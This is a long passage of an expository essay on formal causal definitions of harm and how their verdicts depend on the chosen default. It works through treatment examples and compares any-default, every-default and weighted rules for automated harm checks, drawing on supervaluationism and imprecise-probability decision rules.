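# Judging whether an AI's action is harmful by checking it against a range of defaults

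## What a default is and why definitions of harm need one

Formal definitions of harm attempt to state mathematically when an action makes a person worse off and by how much. Philosophers and lawyers debated harm long before computer scientists, who took it up because software now makes decisions in medicine, finance and transport without the informal understanding of harm that a doctor or a driver has. Harm also concerns lawmakers. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern noted in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that the European Union's proposal for its AI Act used "harm" and "harmful" more than 25 times.

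A definition of harm needs a point of comparison, because "worse off" means worse off than something else. This point of comparison is called the default, and it is what would otherwise have happened or what the person could otherwise expect.

### Why a harm check needs a comparison

Suppose a hospital runs an AI system that proposes treatments, and a harm check blocks any proposal whose estimated harm to the patient is too high. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of the people who get no treatment. If the system proposes a drug for this disease, and a patient takes the drug and dies, the death alone does not show that the drug did any harm, because the patient might have died without it.

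Richens and colleagues object to two ways of defining harm without considering what would otherwise have happened. The first compares a patient's condition before and after the action. They argue that this cannot separate deaths caused by doctors from deaths caused by diseases. The second lists intrinsically bad states, such as pain and disease, and calls an action harmful if it brings one about. Their counterexample is a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief. Owning half a jackpot is hardly a bad state, but the thief harmed the winner, who would otherwise have had all of it.

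Some tests of current AI systems leave the comparison to human judgement. *SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate computers, uses tasks in which the instruction and each screen are harmless on their own but harm the user in combination. It counts an action as harmful if a careful human reader would judge that it harms the person it is done for. The reader supplies the default, probably without noticing. That may be enough for grading a fixed set of tasks, but an automated check needs its default written down.

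### Structural causal models

Working out what would have happened requires a model of causes, usually a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each variable that depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. If the gas is connected, the gas level equals the knob setting, which runs from 0 for off to 3 for high. If someone presses the igniter, the flame equals the gas level. Meat on the grill comes out rare at a flame of 1 and well done at 3. So if the gas is connected, the knob is at 3 and someone presses the igniter, the model predicts well-done meat.

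To find out what a low flame would have done, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and solve the equations again. This replacement is called an intervention. The meat now comes out rare, but the knob stays at 3 because changing the flame affects only the variables that depend on it.

Real cases involve luck and unobserved facts, so many models include background variables with probabilities. Answering a question about a particular patient then takes three steps: updating the probabilities of the background variables using what happened to the patient, replacing the equation for the action, and recomputing the outcome.

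### Harm as expected loss against a default action

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy fits this machinery well. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. That wording leaves open what would have taken the action's place. Richens and colleagues fill the gap with a default action, which need not be "do nothing". For the harm of a medicine they suggest a placebo, and for the harm of medical negligence, standard clinical practice. They define counterfactual harm as

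$$h(a,x,y)=\int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\;\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took, $x$ is the context (such as a patient's medical history) and $y$ is the outcome. The default action is $\bar a$, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have led to, and $y^*$ is each possible value of that outcome. $U$ is utility, a number for how well off the person is. The probability $P$ comes from a structural causal model, updated on what actually happened. The "max" keeps only the possibilities in which the default would have turned out better, so a gain in one possible world cannot cancel a loss in another. Averaging $h$ over the outcomes that $a$ might produce gives the expected harm, which we need in order to check an action before the agent takes it.

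The disease that kills half of untreated patients illustrates how the formula works. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. Richens and colleagues model each patient with three independent background traits: a 50% chance of being robust enough to recover untreated, a 40% chance of resistance to treatment 1, and a 20% chance of a fatal allergy to treatment 2. They assign a utility of 1 to survival and 0 to death.

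Suppose the default is no treatment and a patient dies after treatment 2. The death shows that the patient was allergic but gives no information about robustness, so there is still a 50% chance that the patient would have lived untreated, and the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is zero, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Doctors' preference for treatment 1 therefore makes sense, even though survival rates alone don't justify it.

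These verdicts hold for one default. Richens and colleagues give the figures against no treatment, and the same model yields the others:

| Proposed action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

Withholding treatment is harmless in one column and the most harmful option in the other two. The diagonal entries are zero by definition, because an action can't leave anyone worse off than the same action would.

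Later work keeps the comparison and often makes it explicit. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define the harm an AI system expects from a decision according to its own model of the world, and their notation includes both that decision and the baseline decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action's harm rate as the share of individuals who do worse under it than they would have under some other action that is worse on average, so the rate is undefined until someone specifies that other action.

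The choice of default can matter even when each comparison looks sensible. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, take the existing standard of care as the default and describe an invented tuberculosis clinic that runs two trials. In the first, strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment would, so the clinic adopts them. In the second, weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would, so the clinic switches. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of the patients worse off than no treatment would. The second trial doesn't show this because its default is strong antibiotics, which became the standard of care after the first.

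Sawant and Stensrud conclude that one should compare average utilities instead of counting the individuals who lose. Rankings by average utility cannot form a circle like this, and in their example all three options tie at 3.5 on a six-point scale. However, their alternative still needs a default, because a treatment counts as harmful when its average utility falls below that of the standard of care, and someone has to say what the standard of care is.

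### Harm as an outcome below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues, who expanded their definition in a journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2024), place the default elsewhere. Their default is a level of well-being, the default utility $d$, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Let $X=x$ be the event under scrutiny, $o$ the outcome that occurred and $u$ the utility of an outcome. The event harms a person if two conditions hold, and harms her strictly if a third holds as well:

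- **H1.** $u(o) < d$. The outcome is worse than the default.
- **H2.** There is an alternative event $x'$ and a better outcome $o'$ such that $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.
- **H3.** $u(o) \le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome that would really have followed from $x'$.

The difference between $o'$ and $o''$ comes from the notion of causation in H2, which Halpern developed in earlier work. To test whether $x$ caused an outcome, one may switch $x$ to $x'$ while holding some other variables at their actual values. This handles cases in which one cause preempts another. For example, a self-driving car encounters a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. The injury has a utility of 0.5. If the car had not steered, it would have hit the stationary car and injured Bob far more severely, so $u(o'')$ is 0. But if we remove the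 steering while holding fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car, Bob is unhurt, so $u(o')$ is 1. If the default is an unhurt Bob, H1 and H2 hold and H3 fails. The steering therefore harmed Bob, though not strictly, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Beckers and colleagues consider such cases rare.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, add a measure of how much harm is done. The harm is the gap between the actual utility and the default utility or, if the default is out of reach, between the actual utility and the highest utility an alternative would have brought. In their example, a restaurant bill is 100 dollars and the customary tip is 20%. If each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter, the default utility is 0.2. A diner who has only 5 dollars in cash and tips 1 dollar does 0.04 of harm, because the waiter gets 0.01 and could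 have got at most 0.05. A diner who has 30 dollars and tips 20 does no harm, though the waiter would have preferred 30.

A default action is different from a default utility, but Beckers and colleagues point out that when the circumstances are fixed, one can set the default utility to the utility the default action would have produced.

### Same causes, different verdicts

Philosophers often test definitions of harm on a story in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the bare counterfactual comparative account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

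Both formal definitions match the ordinary verdict that Robin is not harmed if the default is that Robin gets nothing. For Richens and colleagues, who tell the story with Alice and Bob, keeping the clubs is then the default action, so its harm is zero. For Beckers and colleagues, H2 holds but H1 fails, because Robin's outcome is no worse than the default.

The default can change with the background. In one variant, Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. In another, Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a new set at the start of every season. In both, the default becomes "gets the clubs", and keeping them is harmful on either definition. The equation is still that Robin has the clubs if and only if Batman hands them over.

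The restaurant tip illustrates the same point. A customer leaves no tip, and the waiter would have been better off with one. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly everyone leaves one, Beckers and colleagues take receiving a tip as the default, so the customer harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so there is no harm. One can model the golf clubs and the tip with the same causal structure and even the same utilities. Adding more detail about causes can't separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones, because they differ in what the person could expect.

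Changing the default can also change which action is recommended. In *Quantifying Harm*, a doctor chooses between medication, which keeps a patient stable at utility 0.5, and surgery, which restores full health at utility 1 but kills with some probability $p$ below one half. If the patient regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, the default is 1. Medication then causes harm of 0.5 and surgery causes expected harm of only $p$, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has grown used to the medication over several years, 0.5 is a reasonable default. Medication then causes no harm and surgery causes expected harm of $0.5p$, so medication is less harmful.

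### Disagreements about the default

In the tipping case, people who know the local custom will mostly agree on the default, but in other cases they will not. Beckers and colleagues mention a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. People disagree about whether the doctor harms the patient, and the definition can represent this as a disagreement about $d$, in which some set it above the utility of the patient's death and others do not. But H2 also requires an alternative that would have left the patient better off. If two people disagree about whether there was one, they disagree about utilities or about medicine, and choosing a default will not settle that.

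In the other example, a hospital uses an AI system to look for tumours in brain scans because it is more accurate overall than human readers. The system misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may both accept that a human reader would probably have caught it. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best available policy, and that the death should be compared with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. They can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the system harmed the patient.

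The two groups of researchers disagree about much, including whether a default should be an action or a utility, but neither offers a general method for choosing one. Beckers and colleagues write that too many factors bear on a good default for them to give a recipe, that reasonable people can disagree, and that this flexibility is a strength of the definition. Their paper *Quantifying Harm* leaves the question of what determines the default utility to future work. Richens and colleagues treat the default as an input to what they call a harm query. They compare it to the baseline in a drug trial, which the researcher picks and the definition of a treatment effect does not supply. They argue that the wording of a question about harm often implies the default.

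That is tolerable for a philosopher considering one case or a statistician analyzing one trial. But an AI system that screens its own proposals has to apply a default to each of them, usually with nobody available to say which default the question implies. The check lets harm through if the default utility is too low, and raises false alarms if it is too high, flagging actions that would not count as harmful under the correct default.

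### Keeping several defaults

One cautious response is to keep every plausible default instead of picking one in advance. The check then tests each proposed action against every default in this candidate set and combines the verdicts. A candidate set differs from the default interval that Beckers and colleagues introduce in *Quantifying Harm*. In their example, guests at a child's birthday party should bring a gift worth between 15 and 20 dollars. A cheaper gift harms the child, a more expensive one benefits the child, and a gift within the range does neither. The interval separates harm from benefit once people agree on what to expect, while a candidate set is for cases where they do not agree or the system cannot tell whether they do.

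A verdict is robust if it stays the same under every default in the candidate set, so an action can be robustly harmful or robustly harmless. Many actions are contested, meaning that they are harmful under some defaults and harmless under others. A check that blocks only robustly harmful actions allows contested ones, while a check that permits only robustly harmless actions blocks them.

In the hospital example, suppose the candidate defaults are no treatment and treatment 1, the standard care, and any expected harm above zero counts as harmful. Treatment 2 is then robustly harmful, with an expected harm of 0.10 against one default and 0.16 against the other. Treatment 1 is robustly harmless. Withholding treatment is contested, because its expected harm is zero compared with itself and 0.30 compared with standard care. If treatment 2 is added as a third default, all three options become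 contested, including treatment 1, which has an expected harm of 0.16 against treatment 2.

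## Rules for combining verdicts: any default, every default, or a weighted share

A check that compares an action with several defaults has to combine several verdicts into one decision. It could flag the action if it is harmful compared with at least one default, or only if it is harmful compared with all of them. A compromise is to weight the defaults and take an average or a vote.

Let $D$ be the set of candidate defaults, $h_d(a)$ the expected harm of action $a$ when the default is $d$, and $t$ the amount of expected harm the check tolerates, which may be zero. The action is harmful relative to $d$ if $h_d(a)>t$.

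| Rule | Flag $a$ if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Any-default | $\max_{d\in D} h_d(a)>t$ | The action is harmful relative to at least one default |
| Every-default | $\min_{d\in D} h_d(a)>t$ | The action is harmful relative to all the defaults |
| Weighted, by average | $\sum_{d\in D} w_d\,h_d(a)>t$ | The average harm is above the tolerance |
| Weighted, by share | $\sum_{d:\,h_d(a)>t} w_d>s$ | The defaults under which the action is harmful carry more than a share $s$ of the weight |

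The weights $w_d$ are positive and add up to 1, so the weighted average lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged. For the same $t$, the average version therefore flags every action that the every-default rule flags, and only actions that the any-default rule also flags.

People who want to be careful tend to add defaults to the candidate set, but whether this makes the check stricter depends on the rule. Under the any-default rule, adding a default can only add flags, because the maximum can rise but not fall. Under the every-default rule, it can only remove flags, because the minimum can fall but not rise. Under the weighted rule, it can add or remove them.

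The verdicts are easier to combine if the candidates are default utilities, as in the definition by Beckers and colleagues. Only their condition H1, that the outcome's utility is below the default, depends on the default. An outcome therefore meets H1 under every candidate if its utility is below the lowest one, and under at least one candidate if it is below the highest. For the patient who might regard either full health (1) or a stable condition (0.5) as the default, adding 0.7 to the set would change nothing under the "any" or "every" rule. Default actions can't be ordered this way, because the default that is hardest to meet for one action may be easy to meet for another.

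### The treatment model under each rule

The treatment model of Richens and colleagues shows how much the rules' results can differ. Its three traits (robustness, resistance to treatment 1 and a fatal allergy to treatment 2) are independent, so multiplying their percentages gives the share of patients with each combination. Robust patients survive treatment 1 with or without resistance, so the eight combinations reduce to six groups.

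| Patients | Share | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40% | live | live | live |
| Robust, allergic | 10% | live | live | die |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 24% | die | live | live |
| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6% | die | live | die |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16% | die | die | live |
| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 4% | die | die | die |

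The expected harm of an action is the share of patients who die under it and would have lived under the default. Against no treatment, treatment 1 scores 0 and treatment 2 scores 0.10, as before. The other scores also come from the sizes of the patient groups. Withholding treatment scores 0.30 against treatment 1 (24% + 6%) and 0.40 against treatment 2 (24% + 16%). Treatment 1 scores 0.16 against treatment 2, and treatment 2 scores 0.16 against treatment 1 (10% + 6%).

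A theorem in the same paper provides a check on these figures. An action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default. The two treatments save the same number of patients, so when one is the default for the other, expected benefit and expected harm must be equal, and both are 0.16. Distinguishing the two treatments requires comparing them with something else, such as no treatment.

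The next table lists the options that each rule flags, with equal weights for the average.

| Candidate defaults | Tolerance $t$ | Any-default | Every-default | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 |
| No treatment, treatment 1 | 0 | No treatment, treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | No treatment, treatment 2 |
| All three | 0 | All three | Nothing | All three |
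| No treatment | 0.2 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| No treatment, treatment 1 | 0.2 | No treatment | Nothing | Nothing |
| All three | 0.2 | No treatment | Nothing | No treatment |

The rules agree when there is one default and give different but defensible answers when there are two. With three defaults and no tolerance for harm, the any-default rule flags every option and the every-default rule flags none, so neither helps the doctor choose. A tolerance of 0.2 makes the any-default rule useful again, because neither treatment has a harm score above 0.16 against any default.

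At zero tolerance, the average version always agrees with the any-default rule, because harm is never negative and an average of harms is therefore zero only if all of them are. The two rules can differ only at a positive tolerance. With all three defaults, the averages are 0.233 for no treatment, 0.053 for treatment 1 and 0.087 for treatment 2, so only treatment 1 passes at a tolerance of 0.06. An average can also rise or fall as defaults are added. Treatment 2 averages 0.10 with one default, 0.13 with two and 0.087 with three, so at a tolerance of 0.1 it passes with one default, is flagged with two and passes again with three.

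A majority vote among the defaults gives a different result. At zero tolerance, withholding treatment and treatment 2 are each harmful under two of the three defaults, and treatment 1 under only one, so the vote flags the first two and allows treatment 1. That is probably what most doctors would want. But the vote does not distinguish withholding treatment from treatment 2, although the average harm of withholding is more than two and a half times as large.

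### Actions that are their own default

The every-default rule can never flag an action that is itself a default. Since $h_a(a)=0$, the minimum over any candidate set that contains $a$ is zero, which is never above the tolerance. The rule therefore flags nothing in the two rows with all three defaults, where every option is also a default.

This holds no matter how bad the action is. If someone adds "give every patient a lethal dose" to the candidate set, the every-default rule will allow the lethal dose, even though its expected harm is 0.5 compared with no treatment and 0.8 compared with either treatment. Nobody would add that default on purpose, but standard practice is an obvious candidate in almost any field, and the rule can't flag standard practice when it is bad.

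Beckers and colleagues objected that the definition makes the default action harmless. Richens and colleagues reply that the zero means only that an action is not harmful compared with itself, which is trivially true, and that a default is a baseline and need not be the morally preferable action. That is a good answer when someone picks one default to answer one question. Under the every-default rule, though, this trivial zero clears the action, because a single zero is enough.

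One could leave out the comparison of an action with itself. In the treatment model with three defaults and zero tolerance, the every-default rule then flags withholding treatment (harm of at least 0.30) and treatment 2 (at least 0.10) and allows treatment 1, which is much better than flagging nothing. But Richens and colleagues describe a bystander with no duty of care who does not treat a patient. The right default there is no treatment, which is what the bystander does, so the harm is zero. Leaving out that comparison removes the only correct verdict. It also leaves nothing to compare when the set contains only the action itself.

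The weighted rule is less affected, but the zero still lowers its averages. Excluding self-comparisons raises the three averages by half, to 0.35, 0.08 and 0.13.

### Referring contested actions to a person

A three-way check blocks an action if it is harmful under every default ($\min_{d} h_d(a)>t$), allows it if it is harmful under none ($\max_{d} h_d(a)\le t$), and refers everything else to a person. With no treatment and treatment 1 as defaults and a tolerance of 0, the check refers only the decision to withhold treatment. If treatment 2 is added to the defaults, it refers all three options. At a tolerance of 0.2, it refers only withholding treatment with either set of defaults. Adding defaults can turn a blocked or allowed action into a referred one, but never the reverse.

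A reviewer can add something if they know which default applies. Richens and colleagues give two cases that differ only in the default. In both, a patient is given no treatment and dies. In the first, clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, so the default is treatment 1. In the second, the person who gives nothing is a bystander, and the default is no treatment. The harm in the doctor's case is 0.6, because 60% of patients are not resistant to treatment 1 and the patient therefore had a 60% chance of living on it. The harm in the bystander's case is zero. A reviewer who gets the referral "withholding treatment is contested" should therefore find out whether anyone owed this patient treatment, which more medical data would not settle.

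Without such knowledge, referral may achieve little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that judges can't decline to rule on borderline cases of an offence such as drunk driving, so irrelevant factors, such as the weather or the order of the cases, can be expected to affect their rulings. The entry also describes a more hopeful view from the philosopher Asgeirsson. A judge is no better than anyone else at telling whether a borderline case is drunk driving, but someone who knows what the legislators intended may be better at deciding whether it should count as such. By the same reasoning, a good reviewer for contested actions is someone who knows what the affected person had reason to expect.

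### The same rules for vague words

Philosophers worked out the logic of these rules while thinking about vague language. A word such as "tall" has borderline cases, people who are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring them doesn't settle whether they are tall. We could make the word precise by setting a boundary, say 1.80 metres, but many boundaries fit the way people use it. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) proposed a theory, known as supervaluationism, on which a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the language completely precise, and false if it is false on every such way. Sentences about borderline cases are neither true nor false. If we replace boundaries with defaults, "this action is harmful" is true in Fine's sense exactly when the every-default rule flags the action.

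Subvaluationism is the counterpart of supervaluationism, and Cobreros (2013) explains both in *Vagueness*. Under subvaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on at least one way of making the language precise, and a borderline sentence is both true and false. This corresponds to the any-default rule. Both theories count the same sentences as borderline and differ only in how they describe them, and Fine suspected that the dispute might be purely verbal. For a harm check the difference is practical, because contested actions go ahead under one rule and not under the other.

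Cobreros calls the theories duals, which here means that both rules require unanimity. The every-default rule blocks an action only if it is harmful under every default, while the any-default rule allows an action only if it is harmless under every default. Choosing between them means deciding who bears the burden of proof.

Fine's main argument was that the status of a combination of sentences doesn't follow from the status of its parts. If a blob's colour is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both borderline, but "the blob is pink and red" is plainly false, because no way of drawing the boundary makes it both. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is borderline. A truth table with a third value for "indefinite" is therefore bound to get some combinations wrong. Fine called links between borderline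 sentences, like the one between "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red", penumbral connections.

The treatment model also has penumbral connections. With all three defaults and zero tolerance, each option is contested, so the any-default rule flags all three. But a doctor who concludes that all three are harmful is wrong under every default, because whichever option is the default is harmless. The every-default rule can lead to the opposite mistake. It flags neither withholding treatment nor treatment 2, so a doctor might conclude that both are harmless. Yet at least one of them is harmful under each default: treatment 2 if the default is no treatment, both if it is treatment 1, and withholding if it is treatment 2. A check that reports a separate verdict for each default avoids both mistakes.

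The weighted share also has a counterpart. *Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto 2025) gives each way of making the language precise a weight and defines a sentence's degree of truth as the total weight of the ways that make it true. A degree of 1 corresponds to truth in Fine's sense, provided every weight is positive. These degrees obey the laws of probability and so respect penumbral connections. An older approach does not, because it gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees, which makes "he is awake and he is asleep" half true of someone who is dozing off. In the treatment model, with equal weights, the three options are harmful to degrees 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The older approach would make "all three are harmful" true to degree 1/3, while the weighted share correctly gives 0.

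Weighted shares can mislead when many verdicts are combined. Iacona and Iaquinto mention a lottery with 1,000 tickets. Each ticket will very likely lose, but it does not follow that all of them will. Suppose an AI system proposes a ten-step plan. Each step is harmful under exactly one default, a different one for each step, and each of these ten defaults has 5% of the weight. If the check flags a step only when it is harmful under defaults with more than 10% of the weight, every step passes. But the plan contains a harmful step under each of the ten defaults, which together have half of the weight.

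One objection to supervaluationism is that an ambiguous sentence does not become true just because it would be true on each of its readings. This matters less for harm than for logic. If a treatment is harmful under every plausible default, a doctor has reason to avoid it even if philosophers doubt that the sentence "it is harmful" is strictly true. Fine has also moved away from his 1975 account, but the rules for defaults borrow only its structure, so they don't depend on its being the right theory of vague words. A more serious problem is that the rules do not determine which defaults belong in the candidate set, and "plausible default" is itself vague. Fine's theory likewise does not determine which boundaries are admissible, because he took the notion of an admissible way of making language precise as primitive.

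### Unanimity among probabilities

Decision theorists face a similar problem when they don't know the probabilities. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, but someone with a set of plausible probabilities gets a set of expected utilities for each option. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues study rules that all reject an option $g$ if some available option $f$ has greater expected utility under every probability in the set.

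The principle leaves many choices undecided, and the rules differ in how they decide them. The paper's example has two possible states, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.25 and 0.75. Bet $f$ pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, bet $g$ pays the reverse, and bet $h$ pays 0.4 in both.

- Γ-maximin ranks each option by its lowest expected utility. That is 0.25 for $f$ and $g$ and 0.4 for $h$, so it selects $h$.
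- E-admissibility, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if it is best under at least one probability. Either $f$ or $g$ always has an expected utility of at least 0.5, so it permits those two and excludes $h$.
- Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley appears to endorse, excludes an option only if some single alternative beats it under every probability. It permits all three, because $f$ does worse than $h$ when state 1 has a probability below 0.4, and $g$ does worse than $h$ when that probability is above 0.6.

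The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* tentatively traces maximality to the economist Amartya Sen's work of 1970.

The any-default rule resembles Γ-maximin, since both look only at the worst candidate. The every-default rule is closer to Γ-maximax, which ranks each option by its highest expected utility. It is therefore the optimistic rule for approving actions, even though "every default" sounds like a demanding standard. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares both Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax.

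Unanimity can also rank options, and a ranking keeps information that flags lose. Against the three defaults in turn, treatment 1 scores 0, 0 and 0.16, while withholding treatment scores 0, 0.30 and 0.40. Treatment 1 is never more harmful and is less harmful under two of the defaults, even though the any-default rule at zero tolerance flags both. Strictly, Schervish and colleagues' principle would not exclude withholding, because the two options tie at zero when the default is no treatment. Withholding is again being compared with itself there, and nothing can be less harmful than an action compared with itself. Ranking treatment 1 above withholding, which is sensible, therefore requires allowing ties. Even with ties allowed, there is no unanimous ranking between treatment 1 and treatment 2.

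When the candidate defaults disagree about an action, we should treat the verdict as undecided rather than as moderate harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains why by distinguishing indifference from indecision. If I am indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one makes me prefer it, but if I am undecided because my candidate probabilities disagree, the same improvement may leave me undecided. Contested actions are like the case of indecision. Giving an untreated patient slightly better nursing makes withholding treatment slightly better, but withholding it is still harmful compared with treatment 1 and harmless compared with no treatment.

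Checking decisions one at a time can also block a sure gain. The encyclopedia describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias, based on an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse, so someone who takes both is certain to gain 5. But each bet on its own has an expected loss under some of the candidate probabilities, so a check that blocks anything with an expected loss under at least one candidate would block both. Elga used the case to argue against imprecise probabilities in general. Others replied that some decision rules do forbid refusing both bets, or that a rule may legitimately permit it. The narrower lesson for a harm check is that it should assess an AI system's proposed plan as a whole as well as step by step, since a gain in one step may offset a loss in another.

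### Averaging with and without a common scale

Averaging is easy in the treatment model because every comparison uses the same utility, 1 for survival and 0 for death. A harm of 0.10 against one default and a harm of 0.16 against another are both probabilities of an avoidable death, so it makes sense to add them.

Averaging harms across several defaults may amount to using only one. Richens and colleagues allow the default to be random, such as drawing lots between no treatment and the two treatments. Their harm formula averages over what would have happened under the default, so the expected harm against a lottery with probabilities $w_d$ is exactly the weighted average $\sum w_d\,h_d(a)$. Whoever sets the weights has in effect chosen that lottery as the single default, which is a strange choice because hospitals don't usually assign care by lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes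 the same point about probabilities. If we put weights on the candidate probability functions and decide by their weighted average, we are back to a single function, and the disagreement has disappeared. The share version does not reduce to a lottery, because it counts verdicts instead of adding harms.

Averaging at the wrong stage can also override a preference that everyone shares. Suppose two advisers disagree about both facts and values. One thinks event $E$ has a probability of 0.9 and values a proposal at 1 if $E$ happens and −1 if not. The other gives $E$ a probability of 0.1 and values the proposal at −1 if $E$ happens and 1 if not. Each expects 0.8 from the proposal, so each prefers it to a safe alternative worth 0.1 to both. If we first average their probabilities and utilities, $E$ has a probability of 0.5 and the proposal is worth 0 either way, so the safe alternative ranks higher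 even though both advisers prefer the proposal. According to the encyclopedia, when members of a group differ in both probabilities and utilities, no compromise pair of one probability function and one utility function can preserve every preference they all share.

A check avoids this if it works out the harm separately for each candidate and then averages the results. When one action is less harmful than another under every candidate, its average is also lower, whatever the weights. But if the candidates have different utilities, the results need a common unit before they can be averaged. Suppose one candidate measures harm in expected deaths and another in extra days in hospital. Action A causes 0.10 deaths and 2 days, and action B causes 0.20 deaths and 1 day. With equal weights, the averages are 1.05 and 0.60, so B looks less harmful. If we measure the hospital stay in years instead,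 the averages are about 0.05 and 0.10, so A looks less harmful even though the outcomes are the same.

Rules that only count verdicts don't need a common unit, at least at zero tolerance, because a harm above zero is above zero in any unit. At a positive tolerance, each candidate needs a threshold in its own unit. An average needs an exchange rate between the units, but a rough one is often enough. In the example, A is less harmful than B as long as a day in hospital counts for less than a tenth of a death, which people could all accept even if they disagree widely about how bad a day in hospital is.

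## Definitions of harm that already compare against many alternatives

One of the two formal definitions of harm, by Beckers and colleagues, already includes a version of the any-default rule. An action meets this part of the definition if any alternative would have led to something better. Richens and colleagues considered extending their own definition this way but decided against it. The two groups have argued about harm in print since 2022, and their dispute shows fairly well what can go wrong when a check compares an action with many alternatives at once.

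### Comparing with any available alternative

Condition H2 in the definition by Beckers and colleagues requires that some alternative event would have led to a better outcome, without specifying which one. A case from the philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg shows why this helps. The Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. If he had not done that, he would have sprayed both eyes, although he could also have left Batman alone. The spraying did Batman no harm if we compare it only with what the Joker would otherwise have done, but it did harm him if we can also compare it with leaving him alone, as H2 allows.

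On its own, this search would classify almost everything as harmful, including Batman's decision to keep his golf clubs. The default utility in H1 prevents this.

The search covers only the alternatives in the causal model, so someone has to decide which ones to include. Suppose Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. If the only alternative was to let Betty drown, the rescue did no harm. If Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking the arm, and the default is an unhurt Betty, the rescue harmed her. Similarly, Bob, the passenger injured when the self-driving car steered into a fence, claims that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If we add this alternative to the model and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. So people who agree on the default can still disagree about harm if they disagree about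 what else was possible.

### The largest harm over all default actions

Richens and colleagues explain how to get nearly the same verdicts from their own definition. Suppose we know everything relevant about a person, so that each action has a single outcome, and suppose that utility depends only on the outcome. We compute the harm of the action against every action the agent could have taken and keep the largest figure. The action is harmful if this figure is above zero and the person's utility is below the default utility. If $u_a$ is the person's utility after action $a$, the test is

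$$u_a<d\quad\text{and}\quad\max_{a'}\,(u_{a'}-u_a)>0.$$

The second part is the any-default rule at zero tolerance, with every available action in the candidate set. The first part is a cut-off.

Richens and colleagues consider this test essentially identical to strict harm, but the two can give different verdicts when an alternative would have left the person exactly as well off. Beckers and colleagues give two such cases. In the first, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. He would have died without the heart attack too, so the largest harm is zero. But Beckers and colleagues' definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Given that fact, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

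In the second case, someone who cares equally about two children has to choose which one lives. Either choice leaves this person equally badly off, so the largest harm is again zero. If we hold the first child's survival fixed and switch the choice to the second child, both children live. The definition by Beckers and colleagues therefore implies that the choice strictly harmed the person who made it.

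*Quantifying Harm* turns the search into an amount. For an alternative that would have brought about outcome $o'$ instead of the actual outcome $o$, Beckers and colleagues define the harm as

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,u(o'))-u(o)\}$$

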